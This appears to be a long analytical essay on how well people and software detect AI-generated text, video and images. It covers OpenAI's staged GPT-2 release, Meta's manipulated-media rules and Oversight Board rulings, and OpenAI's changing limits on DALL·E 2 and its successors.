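OpenAI worked out much of the plan as it went along. In February it promised only to discuss the strategy again in six months. In May it adopted two policies. Under staged release, it would publish larger and larger versions, with time to study each one. It would also give selected partners early access to the unpublished versions. OpenAI listed mostly practical factors for the May release, such as how easily users could get coherent text from each size and how soon other groups would build something equivalent.

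That August, MIT Technology Review reported that some AI researchers had called the decision a smart precaution and others a publicity stunt. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), a post on fast.ai's site, presented a case for releasing the model, which it said had received little careful thought, but did not say that OpenAI should have released it. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the company. It acknowledged that Photoshop had made fake media possible long before, but argued that fakes had never been so easy to make and that people had never relied so much on social media for the truth.

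The hardest objection for OpenAI to answer was that others could build the same kind of model. It had conceded this from the start, and claimed only that its strategy would limit how many organisations did so at first. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chipmaker Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. But nobody had yet published a model of GPT-2's full size, and two other developers had copied the staged approach.

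OpenAI's general reply to its critics was that the release was an experiment in publication norms. In February it had written that “we are not sure that it is the right decision today”. In November it reported that it had seen “no strong evidence” of misuse. People had discussed using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but the company had found no code for doing so and no actual cases, though it said it could not know of every threat. Its partners at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies had shown that misuse was possible by further training GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist material until it produced propaganda for each ideology.

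Critics of the staged release could take the lack of misuse as evidence that the danger had been slight, and supporters could take it as evidence that the delay had worked. The critics have a somewhat stronger case. The 774-million-parameter version had been public since August, and readers found it almost as credible as the full model, yet OpenAI knew of nobody who had used it for a deception campaign in the weeks that followed.

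### What the credibility surveys measured

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell, and Miles McCain had GPT-2 continue the opening of a New York Times article on foreign policy. One group of respondents read the original article, and three groups each read a different synthetic version. Kreps and McCain asked respondents whether the text was credible and whether they would share it. In their essay on the experiment, reprinted in Majalla as *Not Your Father's Bots*, they explain that they chose the Times for its staid, trustworthy style.

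A majority in every group found GPT-2's text credible. For one synthetic version the figure was 72%, compared with 83% for the genuine article. In the August post that released the 774-million-parameter version, OpenAI said that results like these made it “generally more cautious about releasing language models”.

The question of whether an article is credible is different from the question of whether a person wrote it. Someone can doubt a genuine report because they distrust the newspaper, as some of the 17% who did not find the real article credible may have done, and someone who suspects a machine wrote a story can still believe it. For disinformation, credibility is arguably the better measure, since a propagandist wants readers to believe the story and hardly minds what they think of its author. But when Kreps, McCain and Brundage (2020), in *All the News that’s Fit to Fabricate*, concluded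 that people are “largely incapable of distinguishing” the two kinds of text, they made a stronger claim than credibility ratings alone can support. (Miles Brundage worked at OpenAI.)

The November release relied on a comparison between model sizes. Credibility rose by 0.65 points from the 355-million model to the 774-million one, but by only 0.19 from there to the full model. OpenAI wrote that the small second increase made it "more inclined to release" the full model. The reasoning is sound as far as it goes, because anyone who wanted to deceive could already download the 774-million model. But if a developer compares each version only with the previous one and makes the steps small enough, no single step will look dangerous. The total increase over the three sizes was 0.84 points, and no score for a genuine article was published on the same scale for comparison.

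The choice of samples also matters. A person picked the articles for the Times comparison from GPT-2's output, which OpenAI defended as a simulation of how a real disinformation operation would work. The Cornell researchers also discarded stories with obvious mistakes and kept those with the fewest. One discarded story said that DPRK, the abbreviation for North Korea, stands for the initials of Kim Jong Un's father. To the extent that they did this for every model size, the scores understate the differences between sizes. A small model's best story may be nearly as good as a large model's, but the small model will produce far more unusable stories that somebody has to read and discard. A larger model would help a propagandist mainly by saving labour, which ratings of the surviving stories do not measure.

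The labor GPT-2 could save was a large part of what worried the researchers Kreps and McCain. Writing for Brookings, they warned that it could automate fake news “without requiring an army of human copywriters”.

### GPT-3 and the 52% result

OpenAI tested readers more directly in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), in which Brown, Mann and colleagues introduced GPT-3 and asked people to judge whether news articles of about 200 words were written by a human or a machine. The control articles came from a deliberately weak model, which was small, wrote with extra randomness and received none of the examples given to the other models. Readers classified 86% of articles correctly when the synthetic ones came from the control, so they were paying attention and understood the task. With the largest GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, they classified 52% correctly, barely better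 than guessing. Accuracy fell fairly steadily as the models grew.

OpenAI still released GPT-3, but it did not publish the model. From June 2020 it let approved customers send text to the model on OpenAI's own servers, so it could cut off a customer who abused the service. It could not do that to someone who had downloaded GPT-2. A difference of 0.19 points on a credibility scale had been among the reasons for a release in 2019, but the 2020 finding that readers were close to chance did not prevent one, because OpenAI now had a safeguard that didn't depend on readers.

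A field experiment that year tested people who had received no warning. Kreps and the political scientist Doug Kriner wrote letters on six political issues, used them to train GPT-3 to write hundreds more, and sent about 35,000 emails, some written by people and some by GPT-3, to 7,200 US state legislators. On three issues, the response rates were statistically indistinguishable. On the other three, legislators answered the synthetic letters less often, but only by about 2% on average. Legislators may answer letters they suspect are synthetic, so the response rate measures detection only indirectly, but the experiment is closer to real life than a survey whose participants know that some texts are fake.

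### The cues that readers use

Ordinary readers have not improved much since. Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2023) ran six experiments with 4,600 participants on short self-descriptions of the kind people post on dating, lodging and freelancing sites. Accuracy was between 50% and 52%. Participants largely agreed with one another and were wrong for the same reasons. According to Stanford HAI's *Was this written by a human or AI?* (2023), they took correct grammar, the first person, mentions of family life and a conversational tone as signs of a human author. None of these was reliable, and a language model can produce all of them on request. Hancock worried that developers could therefore optimise a model to seem “more human than human”.

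More recent experiments have mostly found similar results. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), 1,054 participants made 2,318 judgements of news texts and rated the human and synthetic ones almost identically. Models with as few as 7 billion parameters, small enough to run on a good home computer, did as well as GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. In *A moral Turing test* (2026), participants judged short justifications for moral and everyday choices with accuracy consistently above chance, though below 75%.

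In a study published in *Judgment and Decision Making*, Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University had 1,682 adults rate short stories, three by people and three by ChatGPT, and told participants who had written them, sometimes falsely. Readers preferred the AI stories, particularly when they believed a person had written them, according to Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026). The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026) reports that about four in ten participants correctly identified the chatbot's work. That number is hard to interpret without the share of human stories that participants also called synthetic.

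People can mistake a machine for a person even in conversation, where being able to ask questions should make judging easier. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Jones and Bergen had participants chat by text for five minutes with a person and a machine at the same time, then say which was the person. Participants chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 73% of the time when it had been instructed to play a particular character, and 36% of the time when it had not. Because they had to pick one of the two, a general tendency to answer "human" cannot explain the result. Legislators give this result as one reason for wanting chatbots to identify themselves.

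### Why practised readers do so much better

In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, however, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) found much higher accuracy. They hired readers to judge whether 300 non-fiction articles were written by humans or by AI. The majority vote of five readers who often used ChatGPT for writing was wrong about one article. These readers remained accurate even when the researchers had paraphrased the AI-written articles or had a model rewrite them to sound more human.

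Voting explains part of this, because a group can be nearly perfect even when its members are not. If five readers are each right 93% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority will be wrong about once in 300 articles. Voting helps ordinary readers much less. Five people who are each right 52% of the time reach only about 54% by majority vote, even if their mistakes are independent. If they rely on the same mistaken cues that Jakesch and colleagues found, they may do no better together than alone.

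Text length explains another part of the gap, because an article gives a reader more evidence than a few lines from a dating profile. If each paragraph added an equal, independent piece of evidence, a text four times as long would double d′, and a reader with a d′ of 0.5 on the short text would go from 60% to 69% accuracy. Neighbouring paragraphs are not independent, so the real gain is probably smaller, and length falls far short of explaining the whole gap.

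Most of the remainder probably comes from experience with text that readers know is machine-written. People who write with ChatGPT every day read a lot of such text, so they learn to recognise its patterns. Other people may read just as much synthetic text without learning which texts were synthetic, so they have no chance to correct a bad rule of thumb. Short training seems a poor substitute. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarises research on GPT-3 in which untrained readers could not tell its output from human writing, and training raised their accuracy only to about 55%.

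Subject expertise does not help much either, judging by two small studies in Ramos's review. Professional running coaches were often unable to tell whether a language model had written a half-marathon training plan, and eight spine surgery faculty members and trainees could not pick out AI-written personal statements. These experts can judge the quality of a plan or an applicant, but recognising a chatbot's prose is a different skill, and a coach will find nothing to object to in a sensible plan written by a model.

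The evidence from the five readers is limited. They are few, the researchers hired them for the purpose, and the models they judged date from 2024. Their skill also depends on models keeping recognisable habits, which a determined writer can try to remove. An experiment on literary style suggests how. UMSI News' *When AI learns an author's voice, even experts prefer it* (2026) reports that writing experts thought AI stories written from simple instructions were worse than human ones, but often preferred the AI's writing after the researchers had trained the model on an author's books. Preference differs from detection, but the quality the experts found lacking in the first stories may well be one of the signs of machine-written text.

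Whether a release policy should focus on the average reader or the practised reader depends on how the harm happens. The public is the right group to survey if the danger is that people scrolling past a false story will believe it, because a practised reader elsewhere can't help them. But a handful of practised moderators or journalists may be enough to expose a coordinated campaign, in which case a survey of the public will overstate the model's danger.

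Readers also need a model to be released before they can become practised at recognising its text. In February 2019 hardly anyone outside OpenAI had read enough of GPT-2's output to know its typical patterns. Publishing the small model first, followed by a large set of sample outputs in May, at least gave people something to learn from. This seems a better argument for staged release than the one about credibility scores, although it holds only if the larger model's output recognisably resembles the smaller one's.

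### Machines as readers

In 2019, OpenAI hoped that automated detectors would catch some of the machine-written text that readers could not identify. It estimated in August that a detector in regular use would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate, and that existing methods reached the low to mid 90s. The detector it published in November identified about 95% of the full model's output. OpenAI judged this too low for a detector to work alone, and expected detection to get harder as models grew.

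So far that forecast has been wrong for text written entirely by a model. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, compared four detectors and found that one, Pangram, caught AI text reliably and wrongly flagged at most 0.5% of human authors. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, asked general-purpose models who had written a document. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of fully synthetic texts and wrongly flagged only one of 9,687 human-written documents. Even the best models correctly classified only about 80% of text that a person had planned or drafted and a model had written up or polished.

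Desai and colleagues open with an example of how quickly this changed. In May 2026 people accused the eventual winner of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize of using AI. *Granta*, which had published the story, asked Anthropic's model Claude whether AI had written it, and many people mocked the magazine as naive. The prize's organisers cleared the author. Desai and colleagues argue that *Granta* asked only a few months too early.

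### What the delay bought

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages over nine months, which gave its partners time to study the model before everyone had it, and gave the company time to publish a detector and a large collection of sample output. The staged release also set a precedent for other developers. The delay had small drawbacks, mainly some inconvenience to researchers who wanted the full model sooner. It was reasonable because OpenAI could not tell how dangerous the model was, though the company can't show that the delay prevented any harm. Others had already released larger models by the time OpenAI published the full version.

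The credibility surveys were a weaker basis for the decision because they covered only false news, one of the four kinds of misuse on OpenAI's list. They gave the company little information about phishing or impersonation, and none about whether teachers would notice when students handed in machine-written essays, which soon became a problem for schools.

OpenAI's partners were right that readers would believe machine-written false news. Kreps and colleagues also found that reading these articles did little to change anyone's views on policy. A high credibility score was therefore weaker evidence of likely damage than it appeared to be.

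Ratings of single articles also could not show what a propagandist would gain from a cheap supply of them. DC Weekly, a website in a Russian propaganda campaign, later provided a real case. PsyPost reports that the site drew on a narrow range of hyperpartisan sources before it adopted AI, and that it then published more articles, on nearly twice as wide a range of topics, including crime and gun violence, which made it look more like an ordinary news outlet. A survey of 880 American adults found that its credibility had not suffered.

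## Deepfake video and Meta's “average person” rule

Two months after OpenAI published the full version of GPT-2, Facebook (renamed Meta in 2021) announced which synthetic videos it would remove from its platform, which had more than two billion users. OpenAI's partners had asked readers how credible they found the model's stories, and Facebook now made a video's removal depend partly on what an “average person” would notice.

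### What the 2020 rule removed

Monika Bickert, Facebook's vice president for global policy management, announced the rule in January 2020 in *Enforcing Against Manipulated Media*. Facebook would remove a video only if it met both of these conditions:

- Someone had edited or synthesised it, beyond improving its clarity or quality, in ways that “aren't apparent to an average person”, and it would probably mislead someone into thinking that a person in it had said words they did not say.
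- It was the product of AI that “merges, replaces or superimposes content onto a video”, making it look authentic.

Parody and satire were exempt. So were videos that someone had edited only to drop words or change their order.

The rule covered only what people were shown saying, so a fake video of a politician silently taking a bribe could stay up. It also did not cover photographs, audio recordings, or anything made with ordinary editing software, however convincing. In May 2019 a clip of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, had spread widely on Facebook after somebody slowed it down to make her sound drunk. The new rule would not have covered it, because slowing a video down takes no AI.

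Two days after the announcement, Bickert told a congressional subcommittee, in *Testimony of Monika Bickert* (2020), that the policy was meant to prohibit “the most sophisticated attempts to mislead people”. This implies that viewers can cope with the less sophisticated ones. More than 50 fact-checking organisations could rate a photo or video as false, and Facebook would then show it to fewer people and cover it with a warning. But users shared hundreds of millions of items a week, so for most of them the viewer was the only check. Neither the announcement nor the testimony cites any test of what average viewers notice.

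Finding the videos that the rule did cover was also a problem. Bickert told Congress that Facebook learned of violations through its own technical measures or through reports. Users are unlikely to report a fake that an average person cannot recognise, unless they know that the event never took place. The rule therefore depended on detection software more than its wording suggests, and in January 2020 Facebook was still running a public competition to develop such software.

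Meta's staff had to decide what an average person would notice. Meta later told its Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews its moderation decisions, that staff looked for visible signs of editing, such as unnatural facial movements, odd pixelation when a head turns, or a mouth out of sync with the sound. They also checked captions for disclaimers and assumed that nobody would believe something absurd, such as a person surfing on the moon.

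Meta does not seem to have applied the test strictly. In March 2022 it removed a deepfake in which Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, appeared to tell soldiers to surrender, saying the clip broke its manipulated-media rule. Many viewers had mocked the clip for its ill-fitting head and strange voice. Under a literal reading of the rule, the clip should have stayed up, because edits that so many people spotted were apparent to an average person. Removing it was sensible in wartime, but suggests that staff weighed the likely harm as well as the quality of the fake.

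### What viewers could detect under the rule

The Deepfake Detection Challenge competition produced a large public set of real and altered videos of paid actors. In *Deepfake Detection by Human Crowds, Machines, and Machine-Informed Crowds*, Groh, Epstein, Firestone and Picard (2022) used these videos to test 15,016 people, mostly visitors to the Detect Fakes website.

In one experiment, participants saw a real and an altered video side by side and chose the fake. Of those who judged at least ten pairs, 82% scored higher than the competition's leading software, which classified about 65% of unseen videos correctly. This comparison favors people, since pairs are easier to judge than single videos. In the other experiment, participants saw one video at a time. Paid participants were right about 66% of the time, and the software about 80% on the same videos. Averaging many viewers' answers was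 roughly as accurate as the software.

Groh and colleagues then showed participants the software's estimate and let them change their answers. Individual accuracy rose to about 73%, and the participants' averaged answers were more accurate than both the software and the averaged answers of people who hadn't seen its estimate. But when the software was wrong, people who had been right often switched to its answer. People and software also made different errors. Turning faces upside down or covering the eyes made people less accurate but mostly didn't affect the software, so people were probably relying on their ordinary skill at reading faces.

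In *Fooled Twice*, Köbis, Doležalová and Soraperra (2021) tested 210 people on 16 videos and told them that half were deepfakes. Participants were right about 58% of the time. Neither offering money for correct answers nor explaining why detection matters improved their accuracy. They answered “authentic” about two-thirds of the time, which implies that they caught about 40% of the deepfakes and mistook about a quarter of the real videos for deepfakes. They also overestimated how well they had done. This overconfidence matters for a platform because people who think they can spot deepfakes have little reason to look for a fact-check.

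If the average person catches 40% of the deepfakes in these two studies, most of them would have counted as “not apparent.” The studies are therefore better evidence about the videos Facebook promised to remove than about those it left to viewers. They did not test slowed footage or misleading cuts, so they cannot show whether Facebook was right to expect viewers to cope with crude edits.

Viewers did not know the actors in the competition's videos, so they could judge only how the videos looked and sounded. With a politician, viewers can also consider whether the person would say such a thing. In *Human Detection of Political Speech Deepfakes Across Transcripts, Audio, and Video*, Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2024) ran five experiments with 2,215 participants on real and fabricated speeches by Joe Biden and Donald Trump. Participants read a transcript, heard the audio, or watched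 the video with or without sound. They judged more accurately with sound and pictures than from the text alone, and relied more on how something was said than on what was said. Fakes voiced by text-to-speech software were harder to detect than the same fakes voiced by an actor.

This result is in tension with Facebook's decision to single out speech. Meta told the Oversight Board that in 2020 it had considered fake speech the most misleading kind of video and the easiest to detect reliably. If viewers rely heavily on voice and delivery, they have fewer cues for judging a silent fake of someone doing something, which the rule did not remove.

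### The Biden video and the end of removal

The case that ended the rule involved a video edited without AI. In October 2022 President Biden voted alongside an adult granddaughter, placed an “I Voted” sticker above her chest, where she indicated, and kissed her on the cheek. Someone looped the moment of contact so that Biden seemed to be groping her. In May 2023 a Facebook user posted the seven-second clip with a caption calling Biden a “sick pedophile”.

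In *Altered Video of President Biden* (2024), the Oversight Board agreed with Meta that the clip could stay up. It was made without AI and contained no invented words, and anyone could see that the footage was looping. A minority of the Board thought it could still mislead an average user. The disagreement shows a weakness in the test, which is based on whether people will notice the edit, even though the harm depends on what they believe happened. A viewer can see that a clip repeats and still think that the president touched the young woman improperly.

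Fact-checkers had rated other posts of the same clip, but their ratings covered the video and caption together, so they did not carry over to a post with a different caption. This post had only about 30 views, too few to reach the front of the fact-checkers' queue.

The Board upheld Meta's decision but called the rule “incoherent”. It saw little sense in covering words but not actions, or video but not audio, and no reason to treat AI fakes differently from fakes that anyone could make on a phone. It also found that a drafting error in one published version of the policy made that version cover videos that would mislead people into thinking they were AI-generated. It recommended that Meta label manipulated media that broke no other rule instead of removing it.

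The Board argued that preventing people from being misled does not by itself justify restricting speech, and that labels inform viewers while restricting speech less than removal does. Removal can also feed suspicions of a cover-up. But labels may not work. Meta had earlier given the Board evidence that they lose their effect over time, possibly because people see too many of them. The Board also worried that if Meta labelled only a small share of altered items, users would trust the unlabelled ones, so it advised leaving photographs out for now. Some members would have removed the Biden clip even under the existing rules, because they thought no label could undo what looks like evidence of a serious crime.

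Meta accepted all three recommendations. In its reply to the Board, also titled *Altered Video of President Biden*, Meta said it had written the rule when realistic AI content was rare and the main worry was video. It had surveyed more than 23,000 people in 13 countries, and 82% wanted warning labels on AI content that shows people saying things they had not said. Meta began labelling images, audio and video as “Made with AI” in May 2024, and planned to stop removing videos under the old rule that July. In July it changed the label to “AI info”, PhoneArena reported, because the original label had appeared on photographs that people had only retouched with AI tools.

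The 2024 policy still has a realism threshold. Meta may add a more prominent label to "photorealistic" pictures and videos, and to lifelike audio, if they seem especially likely to deceive the public about something important. This threshold is clearly better worded than the old one because a photorealistic video can have visible flaws, so spotting a flaw no longer takes the video outside the policy.

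### From swapped faces to generated scenes

By 2024 the 2020 wording was also out of date. A face-swap replaces one person's face with another's in every frame of real footage, leaving the body, the room and often the voice authentic. Lip-sync fakes change only the mouth. The flaws are therefore in the face or at its edges, where Meta's staff looked for them. A fully generated video contains no real footage, because a model, usually a diffusion model, produces every frame from a written description or a still picture. Some models also add matching sound. On a literal reading of the 2020 rule, such a video does not superimpose anything “onto a video”.

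Flaws in generated video can be anywhere in the scene, and there may be no face to examine. In the best-known such case to reach the Oversight Board, a video of bomb damage in the Israeli city of Haifa, a flock of unrealistic white birds showed that the footage was fake.

Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, compared three ways of making such clips. Google's Veo 3 generated clips from text, Lightricks' LTX Video animated still pictures, and Alibaba's Wan VACE extended real footage beyond the edges of its frame ("outpainting"). The 87 participants, none of whom worked in AI or video, watched 18 synthetic and 18 real clips without sound, as often as they liked. They called 36% of the real clips AI, so calling 36% of the synthetic clips AI would be no better than chance. The sensitivity figures below use that rate.

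| Method and model | Clips identified as AI | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Animated still picture (LTX Video) | 79% | 1.16 |
| Extended real footage (Wan VACE) | 49% | 0.33 |
| Generated from text (Veo 3) | 43% | 0.18 |

Participants could barely tell the Veo 3 clips from real ones. Each method used a different model, so the table cannot show whether the method or the model made the difference. Each method also had only six clips, which designers had picked as the best of several attempts. Participants watched the Veo 3 clips without the sound that the model generates, which might have made the clips easier to detect or more convincing.

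Sarfraz and colleagues conclude that people tend to assume videos are synthetic, but their figures do not support this as a general finding. Participants answered "AI" about 47% of the time when half the clips were AI, a very slight lean towards "real". They showed the suspicion only with scenery, calling 52% of the real environmental clips AI, perhaps because stock footage of landscapes already looks polished.

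Results for older kinds of fake are slightly better. Ebner and colleagues compared people with software in January 2026, in experiments described in Science News' *AI models spot deepfake images, but people catch fake videos*. About 2,200 people rated 200 faces and did no better than chance, while two detection programs scored 97% and 79%. On 70 short videos of people talking, about 1,900 viewers averaged 63%, while the programs were near chance.

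People are not generally better than software at judging video. *Fooling the Mind Twice* (Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which detectors scored between 87.5% and 97.5% on a set of videos where people averaged 63.3%. People did about equally well in both studies, while the software's score changed. Detectors tend to do well on fakes like those they were trained on and badly on unfamiliar ones, which probably explains most of the difference. A platform that relies on software therefore has to keep retraining it, and will be weakest against the newest generator.

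Hashmi and colleagues also tested whether people learn from being corrected. They showed 110 online workers 40 videos from each of two older collections, one of them from Facebook's competition, and gave the right answer after every judgement. Participants then judged the same videos again in a new order. Accuracy rose from 63.3% to 68.0% on one set and from 59.5% to 68.2% on the other, mainly because participants caught more fakes.

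These are small gains for people who had already seen the answers. On the first set, participants changed 27.6% of their answers. Every change either corrects an error or introduces one, so a net gain of 4.7 points means that they corrected about 16% of all judgements and introduced errors in about 11%. They made these new errors on videos they had judged correctly the first time, after being told they were right. Some of this must be carelessness by paid workers, but it is discouraging for any policy that expects people to remember a correction. The experiment also cannot show whether feedback helps with new fakes, because participants saw none in the second round. As in Köbis and colleagues' study, participants were overconfident, this time by about 12 or 13 percentage points.

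### Labels that depend on someone noticing

Companies can mark the clips their models generate so that viewers don't have to recognise them unaided. OpenAI did this with Sora 2, a video generator it released in September 2025. Downloaded videos carried a moving visible watermark and hidden metadata recording their origin. Within days, websites were offering to erase the watermark for free. Once viewers learn to look for a watermark, they may trust clips without one more, and anyone can add a copied watermark to real footage to discredit it.

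According to the Oversight Board's 2026 ruling on the Haifa video, Meta could automatically add its "AI info" label only to still images, by reading the metadata that many generators embed. A video got the label only if the person posting it disclosed the use of AI or if Meta's policy staff stepped in. The stronger "High Risk" labels always required their involvement. None of the labels made Meta show a post to fewer people.

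The Haifa video appeared in June 2025, two days into the war between Israel and Iran, on a self-described news page with 161,000 followers. It received more than 700,000 views. Several commenters pointed out that it was AI-generated, but this had no effect on the post. Six users reported it a total of nine times, but no one at Meta reviewed it. The user who eventually appealed to the Board complained about “terrorism acts” and gave no clear sign of knowing that the video was fake. Meta's software sent the video to fact-checkers, who never reviewed it.

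When the Board took up the case, Meta replied that too much time had passed for a label to help. The Board ruled in March 2026 that the video should have had a “High Risk AI” label, and found that Meta's system was “neither robust nor comprehensive enough” for the volume of AI content. It also pointed to the opposite error, people dismissing real footage as fake, which researchers call the liar's dividend. A fake video can also depict a real event. During the war, Israel's foreign minister shared a video of a strike on Evin Prison in Tehran. The strike had happened, but forensic analysts later judged the video to be probably AI-generated.

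Fact-checkers also provide less protection than they did in 2020. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would replace its fact-checking programme in the United States with notes written by users, so users there now have to notice a fake before they can write a note about it.

The Board's other rulings have mostly asked for labels too. In November 2025 it considered footage of a Serbian protest that had been paired with chants supporting former Philippine president Rodrigo Duterte to look like a rally in the Netherlands. The post stayed up, but the Board said it needed a “High-Risk” label, according to Dataconomy's *Oversight Board permits manipulated Duterte video on Facebook* (2025). The Board also took up a clip of the Hungarian politician Péter Magyar, posted in November 2025 when he was opposition leader. It dropped the case in May 2026, when Magyar was prime minister, because the user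 had deleted the post.

In September 2026 the Board went further and ordered Meta to take down two deepfakes. *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views* (2026) concerns a clip in which a Labour councillor in Scotland appeared to say that refugees were welcome even if they committed rape. The councillor reported it, but nobody at Meta looked at it. When the Board asked, Meta said the clip broke no rules and did not merit an AI label. A majority of the Board found that it was hate speech against refugees and otherwise should have had a “High Risk AI” label.

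The Board described the councillor's video as realistic but noted that, on closer inspection, the sound did not quite match the face. Under the 2020 rule, Meta's staff could have counted that mismatch as an edit apparent to an average person and left the clip up. But people scrolling through a feed rarely look that closely. The second video depicted a Muslim campaigner. Constantin (2026) reports in *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate* that the two rulings came with nine recommendations. Meta said it would comply with the campaigner ruling, *AI-Generated Video of Female Campaigner* (2026), within seven days.

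Board members have also disagreed about how much weight to give a poster's own disclosure. *Meta Must Bring in New Measures To Better Identify AI Scam Content* (2026) concerns a video of an AI-generated Buddhist monk who asked for support during a real peace march across the southern United States. The caption linked to a page selling subscriptions. The account called itself an "AI narrator", and the subscription page described the project as unofficial and fictional. A majority let the post stay, partly because of these disclaimers, but said Meta should have added an "AI info" label. The minority wanted the post removed and found the disclaimers unconvincing, because viewers had to leave the video and click through to other pages to find them.

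## Generated photographs and the limits OpenAI set on DALL·E 2

Meta's 2020 rule did not cover still pictures, and within about two years people with access to the right tool could make a fake photograph by typing a sentence. OpenAI began previewing one such tool, DALL·E 2, in April 2022. Meta could act only on what its users had already posted, but OpenAI ran the generator itself, as it did with GPT-3, so it could choose who used it and what they could make.

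DALL·E 2 is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps, guided by a written description. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 2*, evaluators who compared the model with the first DALL·E, from January 2021, preferred the newer one for photorealism 88.8% of the time.

### The limits of 2022

Two months before the preview, OpenAI invited 23 outside researchers to look for flaws in the model. One of their main suggestions was to begin with trusted users only, and OpenAI agreed. According to Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022), the first group was about 400 people, including some OpenAI staff and board members as well as academics and artists the company had picked. None could use the pictures commercially. In May the company started adding up to 1,000 people a week from a waiting list.

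OpenAI also restricted the pictures themselves:

- Its content policy banned violent, adult and political images, and filters checked written requests and uploaded pictures.
- It blocked photorealistic images of real people's faces, including those of public figures.
- It asked early users not to share any photorealistic image that included a face, even an invented one.
- It put a small logo in the lower right corner of each picture. (On OpenAI's own forum, in *Detecting Dall-E generated images*, a user mentions the logo while asking whether the company also adds an invisible mark.)

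In *DALL·E 2 research preview update*, Jang (2022) tied the request about faces to OpenAI's work on the biases the model had absorbed from its training data, rather than to preventing deception. The model tended to produce stereotypes when users asked for a lawyer or a flight attendant, and OpenAI did not yet have a good remedy. The company said the waiting list would let it learn from real use before many people had the tool. Miles Brundage, then its head of policy research, told Vox that there was also a commercial motive, as some of OpenAI's researchers wanted to release the model because they could see others catching up.

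Jang reported that early users had made more than 3 million pictures. OpenAI's systems had flagged fewer than 0.05% of those that users downloaded or shared publicly, and human reviewers confirmed about 30% of the flags as violations. Even if users had downloaded or shared every picture, there would have been fewer than 450 confirmed violations. This is only partly reassuring, because the figure excludes violations the systems missed, and the early users had good reason to follow the rules, since OpenAI had approved them and they could lose their accounts.

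When OpenAI explained its limits on DALL·E 2 in 2022, it did not cite any estimate of how well people could recognise a generated photograph, although Nightingale and Farid had just published their tests of GAN faces. According to Högemann and colleagues' summary of those tests, untrained participants classified 48.2% of the faces correctly, and participants who had first learned about common flaws classified 59% correctly. Most of OpenAI's limits would have worked equally well however accurate people were, because they applied before anyone saw a picture. Only the corner logo depended on viewers, who had to notice it and know what it meant, and anyone could crop it off.

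### How OpenAI loosened the limits

| Limit in 2022 | What became of it | What it relied on |
|---|---|---|
| Approved users only | Open beta in July 2022, no waiting list from September 2022 | OpenAI's control of access |
| No sharing of photorealistic faces | Not among the safeguards OpenAI listed once the beta began | Users' cooperation |
| No realistic faces of real people | Since March 2025 ChatGPT has produced images of adult public figures unless they opt out | OpenAI's filters |
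| No political content | By 2026, a ban on deepfakes, including political ones | OpenAI's filters |
| Logo in the corner | Signed metadata from February 2024, and an invisible watermark as well by April 2026 | Viewers in 2022, software since |

Competition explains much of the timing. Midjourney opened to the public in the same month as DALL·E 2's beta. In August 2022 Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, which people could download and run on their own computers without any company's filters or waiting list. OpenAI had partly foreseen this. In a document on DALL·E 2's risks, quoted by Vox, it warned that even a harmless preview might lead others to invest more in similar technology.

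OpenAI relaxed its rules on who could use the tool and whom it could depict, but it also added filters. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card*, which describes the 2023 successor, ChatGPT could refuse to write a prompt for a sensitive picture, and separate classifiers screened the text of requests. When OpenAI brought image generation directly into ChatGPT in March 2025, it said it was moving away from blanket refusals and towards preventing specific harms. There is a reasonable case for this change, since a blanket ban on politicians' faces also blocks cartoons and satire, which few people would want a software company to forbid.

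The move from a logo to metadata made the marking harder for ordinary viewers to use. The metadata follows a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) and records where a picture came from. PetaPixel's *AI Images Generated on DALL-E Now Contain the Content Authenticity Tag* (2024) reports that the tag appears only when somebody uploads the picture to a checking website, though Tech Monitor described a visible symbol in the picture's top left corner. OpenAI warned that the metadata was no “silver bullet” because people can strip it out and most social media platforms remove it from uploads.

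In its April 2026 *System Card* for ChatGPT Images 2.0, OpenAI warned that without safeguards, the model's realism could “allow more convincing deepfakes” of real people, places and events. OpenAI tested the safeguards with prompts designed to produce every kind of forbidden image, and an AI grader decided which results broke the rules.

| Mode | Images generated | Rule-breaking images | Caught by the filters | Missed |
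|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3,112 | 685 | 658 (96.1%) | 27 |
| Thinking (plans the picture first) | 6,944 | 464 | 406 (87.5%) | 58 |

OpenAI's headline figure is that about 99% of the results were safe in both modes, but this includes thousands of pictures that broke no rule in the first place. In thinking mode the filters missed one rule-breaking picture in eight, and in both modes roughly one attempt in 120 got a forbidden picture through. That is a good rate for stopping casual misuse, but a determined person could expect to succeed within an afternoon. The figures also combine violence, sexual content and everything else, so they don't measure how well the filters stop political fakes in particular.

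### What viewers could recognise

At least one test used pictures from DALL·E 2 itself. Pocol and colleagues (2024), whose results Högemann and colleagues report, showed 260 people ten real images and ten generated by Stable Diffusion and DALL·E 2. Participants had been told to look for generated pictures, and they identified 68.5% of the real images and 52.6% of the synthetic ones. This gives a d′ of about 0.55, which means they could tell the two apart slightly.

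Later tests are much larger, and their results range from fairly good to hardly better than guessing.

| Test | Synthetic images | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kamali and colleagues | People, from Midjourney, Firefly and Stable Diffusion | 50,444 | 76% of synthetic and 74% of real images identified |
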